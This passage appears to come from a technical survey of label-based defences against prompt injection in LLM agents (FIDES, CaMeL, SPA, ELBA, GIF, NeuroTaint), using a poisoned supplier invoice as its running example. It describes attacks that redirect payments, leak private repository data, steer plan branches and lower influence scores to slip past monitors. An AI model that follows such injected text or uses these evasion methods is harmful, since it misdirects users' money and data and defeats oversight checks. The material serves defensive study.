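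Under the permitted-readers rule, an attacker could still use prompt injection to make the agent send a message, but only one whose contents the recipients may read. The trusted-context rule, used alone, lets the agent send private data as long as it has read nothing untrusted, on the assumption that the user intended it. A developer can require both rules, or accept a call that satisfies either one.

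Neither rule checks whether an action is sensible. If the finance manager orders a payment of €9,000 instead of €900, the payment goes through because the context is trusted.

### Labels in the invoice pipeline

The table below traces invoice 2081 through both integrity lattices and includes the models as writers. "Staff" means the developer who wrote the models' instructions and the clerk who ordered the payments. "Mailbox" means anyone who can send email from Brandt Paper's address.

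| Data | Two-level label | Possible writers |
|---|---|---|
| Email with the altered invoice | U | {mailbox} |
| Reader's extracted details | T ⊔ U = U | {staff, mailbox, reader} |
| Summariser's line | T ⊔ U = U | {staff, mailbox, reader, summariser} |
| Line in memory | U | {staff, mailbox, reader, summariser} |
| Payment agent's context before the lookup | T | {staff} |
| Payment agent's context after the lookup | T ⊔ U = U | {staff, mailbox, reader, summariser} |
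| Proposed transfer | U | {staff, mailbox, reader, summariser, payment agent} |

The bank tool requires T and the proposed transfer has the label U, so the program refuses the call before it reaches the bank. The sender's address is still lost at the second handoff, but the check doesn't need it because the label travels separately. If the bank tool accepts only staff and the payment agent as writers, the refusal can also list the mailbox, the reader and the summariser as the sources to check.

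The program would also refuse the transfer if the reader had misread a genuine invoice or an outside firm's summariser had swapped the number. But it would refuse to pay any correct invoice that arrived by email, too. Because the payment agent looks up all the week's bills together, one emailed invoice would also block a bill that staff had entered by hand.

Costa and colleagues measured this cost with AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent running GPT-4o. With the checks, none did. However, the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking fell sharply in three of the four settings:

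| Tasks completed | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, checks | o1, no checks | o1, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 70.0% | 48.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 96.2% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 87.6% | 17.1% |

The stronger model, o1, did no better on the banking tasks once the checks were on, because the labels caused the refusals and using a more capable planner doesn't change them. Travel tasks were affected least because many of their tools could run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked.

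The zero depends partly on the test setup. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a mislabelled field. They also left out attacks that only changed the wording of the agent's answer, such as making it praise a particular destination, because their policies were not meant to prevent those.

### The GitHub issue

Microsoft's article describes an attack on coding agents that the same loop can stop. GitHub repositories, which hold software projects, can be public or private, and anyone can post an "issue" on a public one to report a problem. An attacker posts an issue that asks for information from a company's private repository to be added as a comment. An employee's agent, which can read both repositories, picks up the issue.

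The agent starts with the context label (T, public). Reading the issue changes the label to (U, public). If the agent then follows the instructions in the issue and opens the private repository, the label becomes (U, private). The agent can still read the private files, since reading them discloses nothing to outsiders. But when it tries to post the comment, the program blocks it.

How much else the program refuses depends on how the developer combines the two policies. These are the results when an agent tries to post a public comment:

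| What the agent has read | Context label | Trusted-context rule | Permitted-readers rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the public issue | (U, public) | Fails | Passes |
| Only the private repository | (T, private) | Passes | Fails |
| Both | (U, private) | Fails | Fails |

If the developer requires both rules, the agent can never answer a public issue on its own. Microsoft's sample policy for a messaging tool is more permissive. The program allows a message if the context is trusted or if every recipient may read the contents, and otherwise asks a person. Applied to GitHub, this policy would stop only the comment in the last row. An outsider could still influence what the agent writes publicly in the employee's name, but could not use the agent to extract secrets.

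That trade-off is reasonable for comments but not for payments. The bank may read the account number on invoice 2081, so the permitted-readers rule would allow the transfer. Costa and colleagues therefore apply a version of the trusted-context rule to the benchmark's payment tool.

### Explicit secrecy

Taint tracking follows data that a program copies or computes with. Data can also affect a result by determining which step the program takes, which Denning called an implicit flow. Suppose b starts at 1 and a program runs "if a = 0, set b to 0". Anyone who then looks at b learns whether a was zero, even if the program left b unchanged.

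Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy* (2016), define what taint tracking can guarantee without following implicit flows. Take the path that the program followed in one run and keep it fixed. Then apply the same steps to data that differ only in their secrets. Under explicit secrecy, the public results must be the same:

if d₁ and d₂ have the same public part, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) have the same public part

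Here d₁ and d₂ are two versions of the stored data, and g is the combined effect of the steps. The integrity version replaces "public" with "trusted" and "secret" with "untrusted". Non-interference is stricter about control flow, because it requires the same public results even when the secrets change which steps the program takes.

Costa and colleagues state that their loop can enforce explicit secrecy. They define the property but don't fully prove that the loop enforces it. They treat the model as deterministic and exclude side channels such as timing. They reject non-interference as too restrictive because, under it, an agent that had called any tool that might read secrets could no longer call any tool that might write something public.

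Without non-interference, an attacker can still delay payments in the invoice pipeline, but cannot choose where the money goes. The attacker's email makes the payment agent's context untrusted, so the program refuses all of Friday's payments, including one that staff entered by hand and that would have gone through without the email. Denning noticed that refusals can also leak secrets. A program with access to a secret number can attempt that many forbidden operations, and an accomplice can learn the number by counting the refusals in the log.

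Explicit secrecy is usually weaker than non-interference in practice, but Schoepe and colleagues show that neither formally implies the other. For example, a program might print a secret number if that number is zero and otherwise print a constant zero. It always prints zero, so it reveals nothing and satisfies non-interference. But it violates explicit secrecy because one path copies the secret to the output.

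The definition also depends on which parts of a system count as data and which as control, a choice Schoepe and colleagues leave to the designer. Only flows through the data count as explicit. Costa and colleagues treat the tools' stored data as data and the conversation as control. Taken literally, this means that when a model reads a secret and types it into a public comment, the comment's words belong to the fixed path, so the definition would not rule out the GitHub leak. The loop still stops the leak because the program labels every argument with everything the model has read, so the practical protection comes more from this cautious labelling than from the formal property.

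### What the guarantee depends on

The labels must be correct when data enters the system, a point the MITRE report also made about integrity levels. Costa and colleagues mention that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses, which could justify trusting that field. But the attacker sent invoice 2081 from Brandt Paper's real mailbox, so the email would pass authentication. If the company labelled the whole email as trusted, the loop would approve the transfer. Microsoft and GitHub label everything from private repositories as trusted, which would include a stranger's email that an employee had pasted into a private issue.

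Missing labels are easier to handle than wrong ones. *APPA* keeps the label established so far and a list of sources that nobody has labelled yet. A call passes only if it would still pass once those sources had labels, so developers can start using the system before labelling every tool.

The tools must also report accurately and completely what data they read and change. If the memory tool returned the line about invoice 2081 without its stored label, and the program treated unlabelled results as trusted, untrusted data would again pass as trusted. A malicious tool could also mark its own output as trusted.

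Finally, the policy has to cover the actions that matter. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that handle a series of requests, describes a trade-off when developers write detailed rules for each tool. These rules can express policies that a simple comparison of labels cannot, but the guarantee then depends on every rule being correct and complete.

Costa and colleagues treat the agent's replies to its user as harmless, but note that the program could check these too. If the payment agent tells the clerk that Brandt Paper's account ends in 7702, and the clerk types that number into the bank's website, the payment goes through without any check.

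The policy must also cover a call's arguments. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues checked only the label on the choice to use the payment tool, not the labels on its arguments. This makes no difference in the basic loop, where the choice and the arguments have the same label. But some designs hide untrusted text from the planner and insert it directly into an argument. The decision to pay Brandt Paper would then be trusted even though the account number was not, and a policy that checked only the choice of tool would let the €8,400 go to the attacker.

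## How labels pass through a model call

A developer can write a fixed rule for labeling the sum of two numbers because it is clear which inputs affected it. Nobody has such a rule for a language model's reply, so Costa and colleagues give each reply the join of the labels on everything the model read, including the descriptions of its tools. This keeps an attacker's text from passing as trusted, but it also blocks many actions that the text did not influence. Several research groups have tried to work out which inputs affected a reply, so that the program can drop the other labels.

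### The argument for caution

The cautious rule follows from three premises:

1. Any token in the input can affect any token in the output, because a model computes each new token from all the tokens before it.
2. Nobody can yet prove that a particular passage had no effect on an output, or put a reliable limit on the size of the effect.
3. A labelling method should be sound, meaning that it never marks data as more trusted than its sources justify.

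The output must therefore carry the join of all the input labels.

Few researchers dispute that any input token can affect a model's output. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same premise but adds that the effect may be weak. The premise about proof is more open to challenge, because it describes the current state of research. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists how labels pass through language models as an open problem. For now, it accepts giving the output the union of the input labels as the only safe assumption.

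### Label creep

Suppose the accounts clerk asks the payment agent, in one session, to look up a courier's opening hours on a public web page, pay the office rent, email the landlord and delete a duplicate calendar entry. The clerk has typed in the rent amount and the landlord's account number, so both are trusted.

| Job | Context label before the call | Result under the trusted-context rule |
|---|---|---|
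| Read the courier's web page | T | Runs, and the context label becomes U |
| Pay the rent | U | Refused |
| Email the landlord | U | Refused |
| Delete the calendar entry | U | Refused |

None of the refused jobs depends on the opening hours. If the agent had read the web page last, all four would have gone through.

As with Biba's low-water mark, the label can't recover during the session. *APPA* has a finite set of labels, so the label can drop only a limited number of times, and with two labels a single web page is enough to take it to the lowest level. A label that lists possible writers degrades more slowly, but eventually every piece of data ends up labelled "everything", which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion.

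Label creep can also weaken security when a program asks the user to confirm each blocked call. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *RTBAS* that people who face constant requests start approving them without thinking, or stop using the system.

### A paraphrase and a one-word answer

To drop a label safely, a program has to know that the input made no difference, and the output often gives no clue. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, studied 9,083 cases in which a program inserts a value into a prompt and uses the model's reply. They sorted the cases by how much of the value survives:

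| What survives | Example |
|---|---|
| The wording | "GDP of France" appears in the answer |
| The meaning | "fix the login bug" becomes "Resolve the authentication issue" |
| The main points | A 500-word document becomes two sentences |
| A single signal | A product review becomes the score "4" |
| Nothing visible | The model shows no trace of a standard instruction |

Searching for copied text works well only for the top row. Two versions of the invoice pipeline show how hard the other rows can be.

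In the paraphrase case, a supplier's email says "Kindly remit all sums owed to our new bank". The summariser writes "Supplier has switched accounts; future payments go there". The two sentences share no words, yet the email is the only source of the claim.

In the one-word case, the company has put a disputed invoice on hold. According to a paragraph in the supplier's email, the two sides settled the dispute by phone. The payment agent queries another model about whether it may now pay, and the model outputs "Yes", though it would have output "No" without that paragraph.

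Xu, Meng and colleagues built a system that predicts whether a value's content carries over into the reply. On 353 pairs labelled by experts, it reached an F1 score of 0.923. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases found, and 1 is perfect. But a model had filled in plausible values for the programs' variables, so these pairs mostly show what happens to ordinary text, and an attacker can choose text that behaves differently.

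### Regenerating the answer

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, found a way to drop labels without having to trust an estimate of influence. Their system works in four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt x and all the documents C, and get an answer y.
2. Look for a more trusted label whose documents, C′, would make the model almost as likely to write y.
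3. Run the model again on the prompt and C′ only, and get a new answer y′.
4. Discard y and return y′ with the more trusted label.

"Almost as likely" means

perplexity(y | x, C′) − perplexity(y | x, C) ≤ λ

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model, and the developer chooses the tolerance λ.

The comparison in step 2 can go wrong, and an attacker can try to manipulate it. But the model never receives the dropped documents in step 3, so their text can't shape the answer the system returns, and the method doesn't need to detect their influence. If the system wrongly drops the supplier's email in the paraphrase case, the new summary cannot mention a switched account. In the one-word case, the second run answers "No".

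The researchers tested it on two versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023:

| Test | Measure | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records in 14 documents, each with its own label | Found exactly the right sets of documents | 86% | 86% |
| Trusted and untrusted news articles | Improved the label where this was possible | 57% | 39% |
| Conversations with an agent | Improved the label where this was possible | 85% | 95% |

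The agent test included only 20 conversations where improvement was possible. Asking the model which documents it had used worked much worse on the personal records, where its answers were exactly right 2% and 13% of the time. In the news test, the smaller model dropped an article that the answer needed in 23% of the cases where it improved the label. The new answer is then less useful, but its label is still correct.

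Regeneration would let the payment agent pay the rent, since the agent can produce the same request without the courier's web page. It doesn't help with invoice 2081, because the account number appears only in the untrusted email. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also degrade the service by adding distracting text that keeps the system from finding a better label. Zhong and colleagues estimate that searching for a better label takes 16 to 64 extra model calls with four to six levels of labels. If the developer knows in advance that an action needs trusted data, the program can skip the search and give the model only trusted documents.

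Untrusted documents can weaken the guarantee because they help produce the first answer, which determines which documents the system keeps. This matters little with two labels, because the attacker can only affect whether a trusted answer is available. If there are many labels, the attacker might steer the system towards one trusted set of documents over another, which is an implicit flow.

Quotation is the other weak point. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that a trusted source can endorse an untrusted statement by repeating it, as when an IT administrator confirms a command from a website. This is reasonable if the administrator checked the command. But if a colleague pastes an attacker's email into a trusted folder, the system can regenerate its answer from the copy and label that answer trusted.

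### Screening with attention or a judge

Zhong and colleagues also remove text, but they choose it with a faster method. A screener marks the parts of the conversation that matter for the agent's next reply or tool call. The program hides the other parts from the model and ignores their labels. If the remaining labels violate the policy, the program asks the user to confirm the call.

One screener is a second language model that judges which parts of the input are relevant. The other is a small neural network trained on attention scores, which estimate how much each input token contributed to an output. In AgentDojo's simulated tasks, the system stopped every attack that violated its policies, and the number of tasks agents completed under attack fell by less than 2%.

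A low attention score is weak evidence that a passage had no effect. Zhong and colleagues scored 3,424 pairs of inputs and tool calls on a scale from 0 to 1. For Claude's tool calls, 44% of the inputs that a call depended on scored below 0.2, compared with 14% for GPT-4o's. In this design, wrongly dismissing a passage mostly reduces usefulness, because the passage is removed from the model's input along with its label.

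However, the screener reads the attacker's text. If it can also hide trusted passages, an attacker may be able to change an action even when the agent sees none of the attacker's text. Suppose the clerk has told the agent to hold the rent until the landlord signs a new lease. Text on the courier's page causes the screener to classify this instruction as irrelevant and hide it. The agent then pays early, having read only trusted text, and the transfer gets the label T. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this problem in the two-label case by keeping every trusted document. AgentDojo's standard attacks don't test for it because they target the agent, not a screener.

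### Measuring influence inside the model

Štorek and colleagues at Columbia University measure how strongly a passage affects an output without removing it. A model represents each token as a list of numbers. Their method, Geometric Information Flow (GIF), estimates how much small random changes to a passage's numbers would shift the model's next-token probabilities, with a larger shift indicating a stronger influence.

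In one example, an agent screening job applications follows an instruction hidden in a CV to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 bits to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

The score is

GIF = ½ [log(1 + τλ₁) + log(1 + τλ₂) + …]

Here τ is the size of the random changes, and each λ measures how strongly a change in one direction moves the output. Štorek and colleagues prove that the true flow of information is at most

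GIF + o(τ)

where o(τ) is an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as the changes shrink. A computer has checked the proof.

The theorem covers only tiny changes around one fixed prompt, whereas an attacker writes a whole paragraph. As a result, more persuasive text can get a lower score. When a model chooses between two words, the score depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.999. If the supplier's paragraph makes the model almost certain of "Yes", small changes to the paragraph will barely affect the answer. The score can then be 250 times smaller, even though deleting the paragraph would reverse the decision.

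Štorek and colleagues mostly use the scores to rank passages, which avoids part of this problem because the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every passage. But a ranking shows only which passage mattered most, and dropping a label needs evidence that a passage didn't matter. An attacker could also lower a passage's rank by repeating the same claim in several places. GIF changes one passage while holding the others fixed, so each copy may seem unimportant.

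GIF detected ordinary attacks well. The researchers measured how often a run with a successful attack scored higher than a run without one; guessing would give 0.5. With the five most influential tokens in AgentDojo runs, GIF averaged 0.75 across six models and their version of the RTBAS attention method averaged 0.56. With the top fifty tokens, the figures were 0.91 and 0.84. They also gave a small judging model, Qwen 3 8B, the three most influential passages for each action. On two prompt-injection benchmarks, it performed about as well as GPT-5.5 reading the whole record, at less than an eightieth of the cost.

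A model with 0.6 billion parameters could compute the scores for much larger models with almost no loss in detection. This would let a company use GIF with a commercial model whose internals it cannot see. But an attacker could download the same small model and revise a paragraph until its score fell. The benchmark didn't include such attacks, so the results don't show how well GIF would detect them.

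### Tracing influence after the action

NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, introduced in April 2026, examines the record of a run after it has ended. For each sensitive tool call, it looks for a connection to untrusted text in several ways:

- It adds a unique marker to untrusted text when the text arrives, and checks whether the marker appears in the call.
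- It looks for shared wording.
- It compares meanings, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. It does this for whole documents and for short sections.
- If it finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if a neutral placeholder had replaced the untrusted text.

Comparing meanings could catch the paraphrase case, and the question about the placeholder could catch the one-word case.

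Cai and colleagues built a test of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted text had a real influence in half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint reached an F1 score of 0.928 and missed 13 of those 200 cases. In ten of the misses, repeated paraphrasing or a delay in memory had weakened the similarity. In the other three, the untrusted text had changed the action but left little trace in the call.

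The baseline, based on Costa and colleagues' system, had an F1 score of only 0.522, but this is a poor measure of how well the cautious rule protects an agent. Flagging all 400 scenarios would catch every real case with 50% precision, for an F1 score of 0.667. Cai and colleagues also say the baseline misses a redirected tool call, in which a poisoned search result makes the agent send its research to an attacker's website. But Costa and colleagues' loop applies the context label to the choice of tool, so a policy requiring trusted context would block that call. NeuroTaint's advantage is that it can distinguish real influence from a harmless sequence in which an agent reads a web page and later sends a message.

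An attacker can try to defeat the placeholder question by sending two emails that make the same false claim. NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time, so it can miss both emails because either one alone would have led the agent to pay. The attacker can also write text to influence the judging model, which reads the original conversation for comparison. Even a correct verdict comes after the agent has sent the money, so NeuroTaint can help investigators find the email behind a bad payment but can't replace a check beforehand.

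### Graded labels

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing yes-or-no labels with graded ones that would record how much information an output carries about each source. It also suggests that researchers could remove or change inputs and measure the effect on the agent's actions, or study the model's internals well enough to build a simpler, faithful version whose information flows a program can track.

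Graded labels would record how much an output depends on each input, which the join discards. The rent payment might depend very little on the courier's web page, while the transfer for invoice 2081 would depend heavily on the supplier's email. A developer could then set a low limit on such dependence for payments and a higher one for calendar entries.

But the amount of information doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it can do. Choosing between two bank accounts or answering "Yes" or "No" takes only one bit, while a polite reply to a customer may safely carry hundreds of bits from the customer's email. A limit low enough to protect the choice of account would block the reply, so developers would need separate limits for different actions and arguments. They would also need scores that stay accurate when someone is trying to lower them, which neither GIF nor NeuroTaint has demonstrated.

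Until then, it is safer to let influence scores add restrictions than remove labels. A high score for the supplier's email could stop a payment that a loose policy would otherwise allow, or show the clerk which line to check. If an attacker lowers the score, the company loses a warning, but the transfer still carries the label U.

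## Hiding untrusted text from the planning model

One way to avoid label creep is to keep untrusted text away from the planner. If the planner never reads an outsider's email, its context label stays at T and it can still choose consequential actions. Another model then has to read the email.

### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models and a controller. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, takes the user's requests and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, so an attacker who controls it can affect only the text it produces. The controller, an ordinary program, stores untrusted text in variables and gives the planner only the variables' names.

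Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The planner asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The controller does so and tells the planner only that $VAR1 now exists.
3. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller puts the email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the reply as $VAR2.
5. The planner writes "Your latest email, summarised: $VAR2", and the controller fills in the text when it displays the answer.

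Showing the summary to the planner would defeat the pattern, even though the summary is short and came from the company's own model. An attacker can write an email that instructs the quarantined model to end its summary with "The user also wants all invoices forwarded to this address". A planner that reads this sentence could then forward the invoices, which the quarantined model has no means of doing. Passing the text through several models first doesn't prevent this, because each reply can repeat the instruction in different words.

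Willison makes one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the model's output is one of those categories and pass it to the planning model.

Willison also called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets untrusted text through to the planner can undo all the protection.

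### CaMeL and FIDES

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a gap in the pattern. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner never reads the notes, but the quarantined model has to find the address in them, and an instruction hidden there can make it return the attacker's address. The assistant then sends the document as planned, but to the attacker. Invoice 2081 would get through in the same way.

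The DeepMind team's system, CaMeL (2025), therefore tracks values as well as hiding them. Its planner writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python before the system reads any data. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each variable's value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the tool's policy. If the quarantined model found Bob's address in an untrusted file, the interpreter can ask the user before sending anything there.

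In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built on their taint-tracking loop, the planner still chooses one tool call at a time. When a tool returns a result, the program compares each field's label with the context label. It shows the planner the fields that would leave the context label unchanged and replaces the others with variable names. For example, the planner might see when an email arrived but not what it says. The planner can ask to open a variable, but its context label then drops to U.

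Suppose a user asks each system to summarise three emails and send the summary to Dana on Slack. CaMeL's planner would write something like this:

```
emails = get_latest_emails(3)
summary = query_quarantined_llm("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_message(recipient="Dana", message=summary)
```

The planner's work is then finished. The interpreter fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarise them, checks the policy and sends the message.

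FIDES reaches the same result in stages:

1. The planner requests the three emails. The program fetches them and returns variable names in place of the untrusted fields.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise those variables. The program stores the summary in a new variable and returns its name.
3. The planner requests a message to Dana and gives the new variable's name as the text. The program checks the labels, inserts the summary and sends it.

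In both traces, the choice of tool and the recipient are labeled T, and the message is labeled U. A developer can allow these calls by requiring the recipient, but not the message, to be trusted. An email can still corrupt the summary, for example by making the quarantined model return an empty one, but it can't redirect the message or add another action.

CaMeL uses fewer tokens than FIDES because it calls the planner only once. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Its version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it resent the whole history to the planner at every step, but FIDES's planner can change its plan partway through a task.

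### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final reply solve it whatever the data contain. Summarising three emails and sending the result to Dana is data-independent, since the same three calls work for any emails. "Create a calendar entry if one of my emails asks for a meeting" is data-dependent, because the right calls depend on what is in the mailbox.

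A planner that can't see the data can still prepare for situations it can predict. Foerster and colleagues had their planner write programs with a branch for each screen state that might come up, such as a cookie banner or a browser that was already open. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. About half of the steps in a typical program never ran.

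Writing plans in advance worked better than one might expect. An ordinary agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 automatically scored tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. The defended agent solved 28% of those tasks on its first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. But someone has to pick out the successful attempt, and in real use a failed attempt may already have changed something.

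Planning ahead also requires knowing what each action will do. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that neither browser actions nor a website's raw programming interface gives a planner a complete set of actions with known effects. For example, a click at certain coordinates might open a menu or delete a file.

In some tasks, the data determines which steps the agent must take. If a user tells the agent to do ten jobs listed in a colleague's email, a program written before the agent reads the email can't contain the right calls. FIDES's planner can open the email, but the trusted-context rule then blocks every consequential job on the list unless a person endorses the email or approves the calls.

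### Typed outputs

FIDES has a compromise for when the planner needs only a small fact from untrusted text. The planner sends the quarantined model a question and specifies the type of answer. The program enforces the type with constrained decoding, which excludes any token that would break the required format.

| Type | Example | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | Does any email ask for a meeting? | 1 bit |
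| Choice from a list of n | Schedule a meeting, forward the email or reply | log₂ n bits (1.58 for three options) |
| String | A summary | No fixed limit |

The type becomes part of the label. An answer to the meeting question has the label (U, Boolean), and a summary of the same emails has the label (U, string). A policy can let the planner act on data with the first label but not the second. If the answer is "true", the planner calls the quarantined model to extract the date and the participants into a variable, then passes the variable's name to the calendar tool without reading the details.

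Costa and colleagues argue that a Boolean on its own is unlikely to carry a prompt injection, and they are right, since neither "true" nor "false" can contain a command. A Boolean also limits how much information an attacker can steal through one answer. But it can still determine whether a payment is made, and graded labels have the same problem.

Suppose the company pays only approved invoices. The amount comes from its own purchase order and the account from its signed contract, so both have the label T. The planner sends the quarantined model the question "Is this invoice approved?" and allows only a Boolean answer. If Brandt Paper writes "Approved by finance" on an invoice that nobody has approved, and the quarantined model returns "true", the company pays it.

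Whether a Boolean is safe therefore depends on what the system does with each answer. Willison describes a design in which a sub-agent checks whether each file is one of this month's invoices and returns a Boolean. The system then sends the relevant files to the accounting department. A supplier could get an irrelevant file forwarded, but suppliers are already allowed to write to that department. They have no right to approve their own invoices, so the planner should use the company's approval records to find out whether an invoice has been approved. That answer would have the label T.

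Several small answers can also together convey a larger piece of information. Fourteen Booleans are enough to specify any four-digit number, such as the last four digits of a bank account number. FIDES's labels don't show how many Booleans were combined, because the join of two Boolean labels is still Boolean. An attacker can't choose the planner's questions, so this matters mainly when a planner asks many questions about the same document.

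Foerster and colleagues showed that attackers can exploit a plan's branches in practice. In an attack they call branch steering, the attacker makes the quarantined model report something false, so the program takes the branch the attacker wants without any change to the plan. They placed fake cookie notices inside advertisements. The plan included a routine step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site.

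Checking the page's underlying code stopped this attack for one kind of advertisement but failed for another. A second model that reviewed the screenshot had trouble catching fake notices without also blocking genuine work. The researchers left out CaMeL's and FIDES's data policies because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to. Their attacks also worked through screen coordinates, which carry more than one bit. Writing a rule for a bank transfer is easier, but the approval example shows that the rule has to cover the decision as well as the amount and the account.

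### Labelling the branch

The unapproved payment is an example of an implicit flow. A plan for it might read:

```
if invoice_is_approved:
    transfer(amount=order.amount, account=contract.account)
```

Both arguments are trusted, so a check of the arguments alone would allow the transfer, even though the untrusted email determined whether it took place. FIDES tracks this influence by labeling the planner's context (U, Boolean) after the planner reads the answer. The transfer then goes through only if the developer has decided to accept that label.

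*SPA* (August 2026) also has the planner write a complete plan before any tool runs, and it labels each branch by the data that selected it:

label inside the branch = label outside the branch ⊔ label of the condition

Here the label outside the branch is T and the condition has the label U because it came from the supplier's email, so the label inside is T ⊔ U = U. Every step inside the branch gets this label, even if all its arguments are trusted. The transfer requires T, so the program rejects the plan. The program also applies U to the "else" branch, since it can't determine in advance which branch will run.

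Loops follow the same rule. If a plan sends a reminder for each email in a folder, anyone who can send email to that folder can influence how many reminders go out. The program therefore adds the folder's label to every step inside the loop, even if the reminder's text is fixed.

A checker can do all this before execution because the plans are simple. The planning language has only six kinds of steps: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, asking the quarantined model, displaying something to the user, branching and looping. It allows no arithmetic or custom functions, so the plan shows which data each step depends on. Variables set inside a branch disappear when the branch ends, which rules out Denning's example, in which a variable revealed a secret even though the program left it unchanged.

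If the check fails, the task ends. The system doesn't give the planner a reason or let it try again, so the planner can't keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes. The check uses only the plan and the labels, so a rejection reveals nothing about the hidden values.

These rules are stricter than explicit secrecy, the property Costa and colleagues aim for, requires, and they block more work. If the messaging tool requires trusted input, the task "If the courier's email reports a delay, tell the warehouse" fails. The summary for Dana fails too, because the check combines the labels of all arguments and can't require trust for the recipient alone. *SPA* suggests separate requirements for each argument as a future improvement.

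### Sub-agents that keep their tools

A quarantined model has no tools, so the planner must foresee everything the model might need to look up when it reads an email. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, May 2026) introduced an approach in which a sub-agent may read untrusted text and still use tools, as long as each tool call passes a label check.

In Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, an agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, a language whose types can specify which outside effects a program may have. Before each program runs, a type checker rejects it if it could do something its type forbids, such as writing to a file, and the model tries again. An agent's program can also call another agent, which must work under the same or stricter restrictions. Zhou and colleagues prove that whatever the language guarantees for ordinary programs of a given type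 also holds for programs containing such calls.

ELBA handles information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library. Each running computation has a current label, which works like Biba's low-water mark. A parent agent can run a sub-agent in a separate compartment, so the sub-agent's label drops as it reads but the parent's stays the same. The parent receives the result sealed and can pass it to a tool without opening it.

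In the invoice pipeline, a sub-agent could read Brandt Paper's email, find the account number and check it against the signed contract. With a quarantined model, the planner would have had to plan that check without seeing the email. If the sub-agent then tried to pay the invoice, the bank tool would reject the payment because the sub-agent's label had already dropped to U.

*APPA* similarly creates an isolated branch of an ordinary agent when it is needed, so developers don't have to maintain two permanently separate models.

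ELBA's sub-agents have tools, unlike a quarantined model, so ELBA's security depends more on its policy. An attacker who controls a sub-agent can try every tool it has, and even a web search can send private data to an outsider in the search terms. If a developer forgets to write a rule for the search tool, the sub-agent can leak data this way.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. Even without policy checks, hiding text reduced the number of successful attacks on GPT-4o from 152 to 21. The remaining 21 were possible because the planner could open variables and then act on what it read. When the researchers removed that option, no attacks succeeded even without policy checks. With the checks on, FIDES also stopped every attack, and it usually completed more tasks than the ordinary loop with the same kind of checks:

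| Tasks completed with policy checks, no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, GPT-4o | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Ordinary loop, o1 | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES, o1 | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |
| Share of tasks that are data-independent | 95.0% | 90.0% | 56.2% | 57.1% |

The last row shows roughly the most FIDES could achieve under these policies. With o1, FIDES reached that level in banking and came close in Slack, so a better planner would improve little there. In the office and travel tasks, the planner was the main limit. GPT-4o often confused variable names or opened data it didn't need. The tested version of FIDES did not enforce output types, so these results don't show how well typed outputs work.

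The limit is only approximate, because a planner can sometimes complete a data-dependent task without reading the untrusted data. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions. It guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success, and the change violated no policy.

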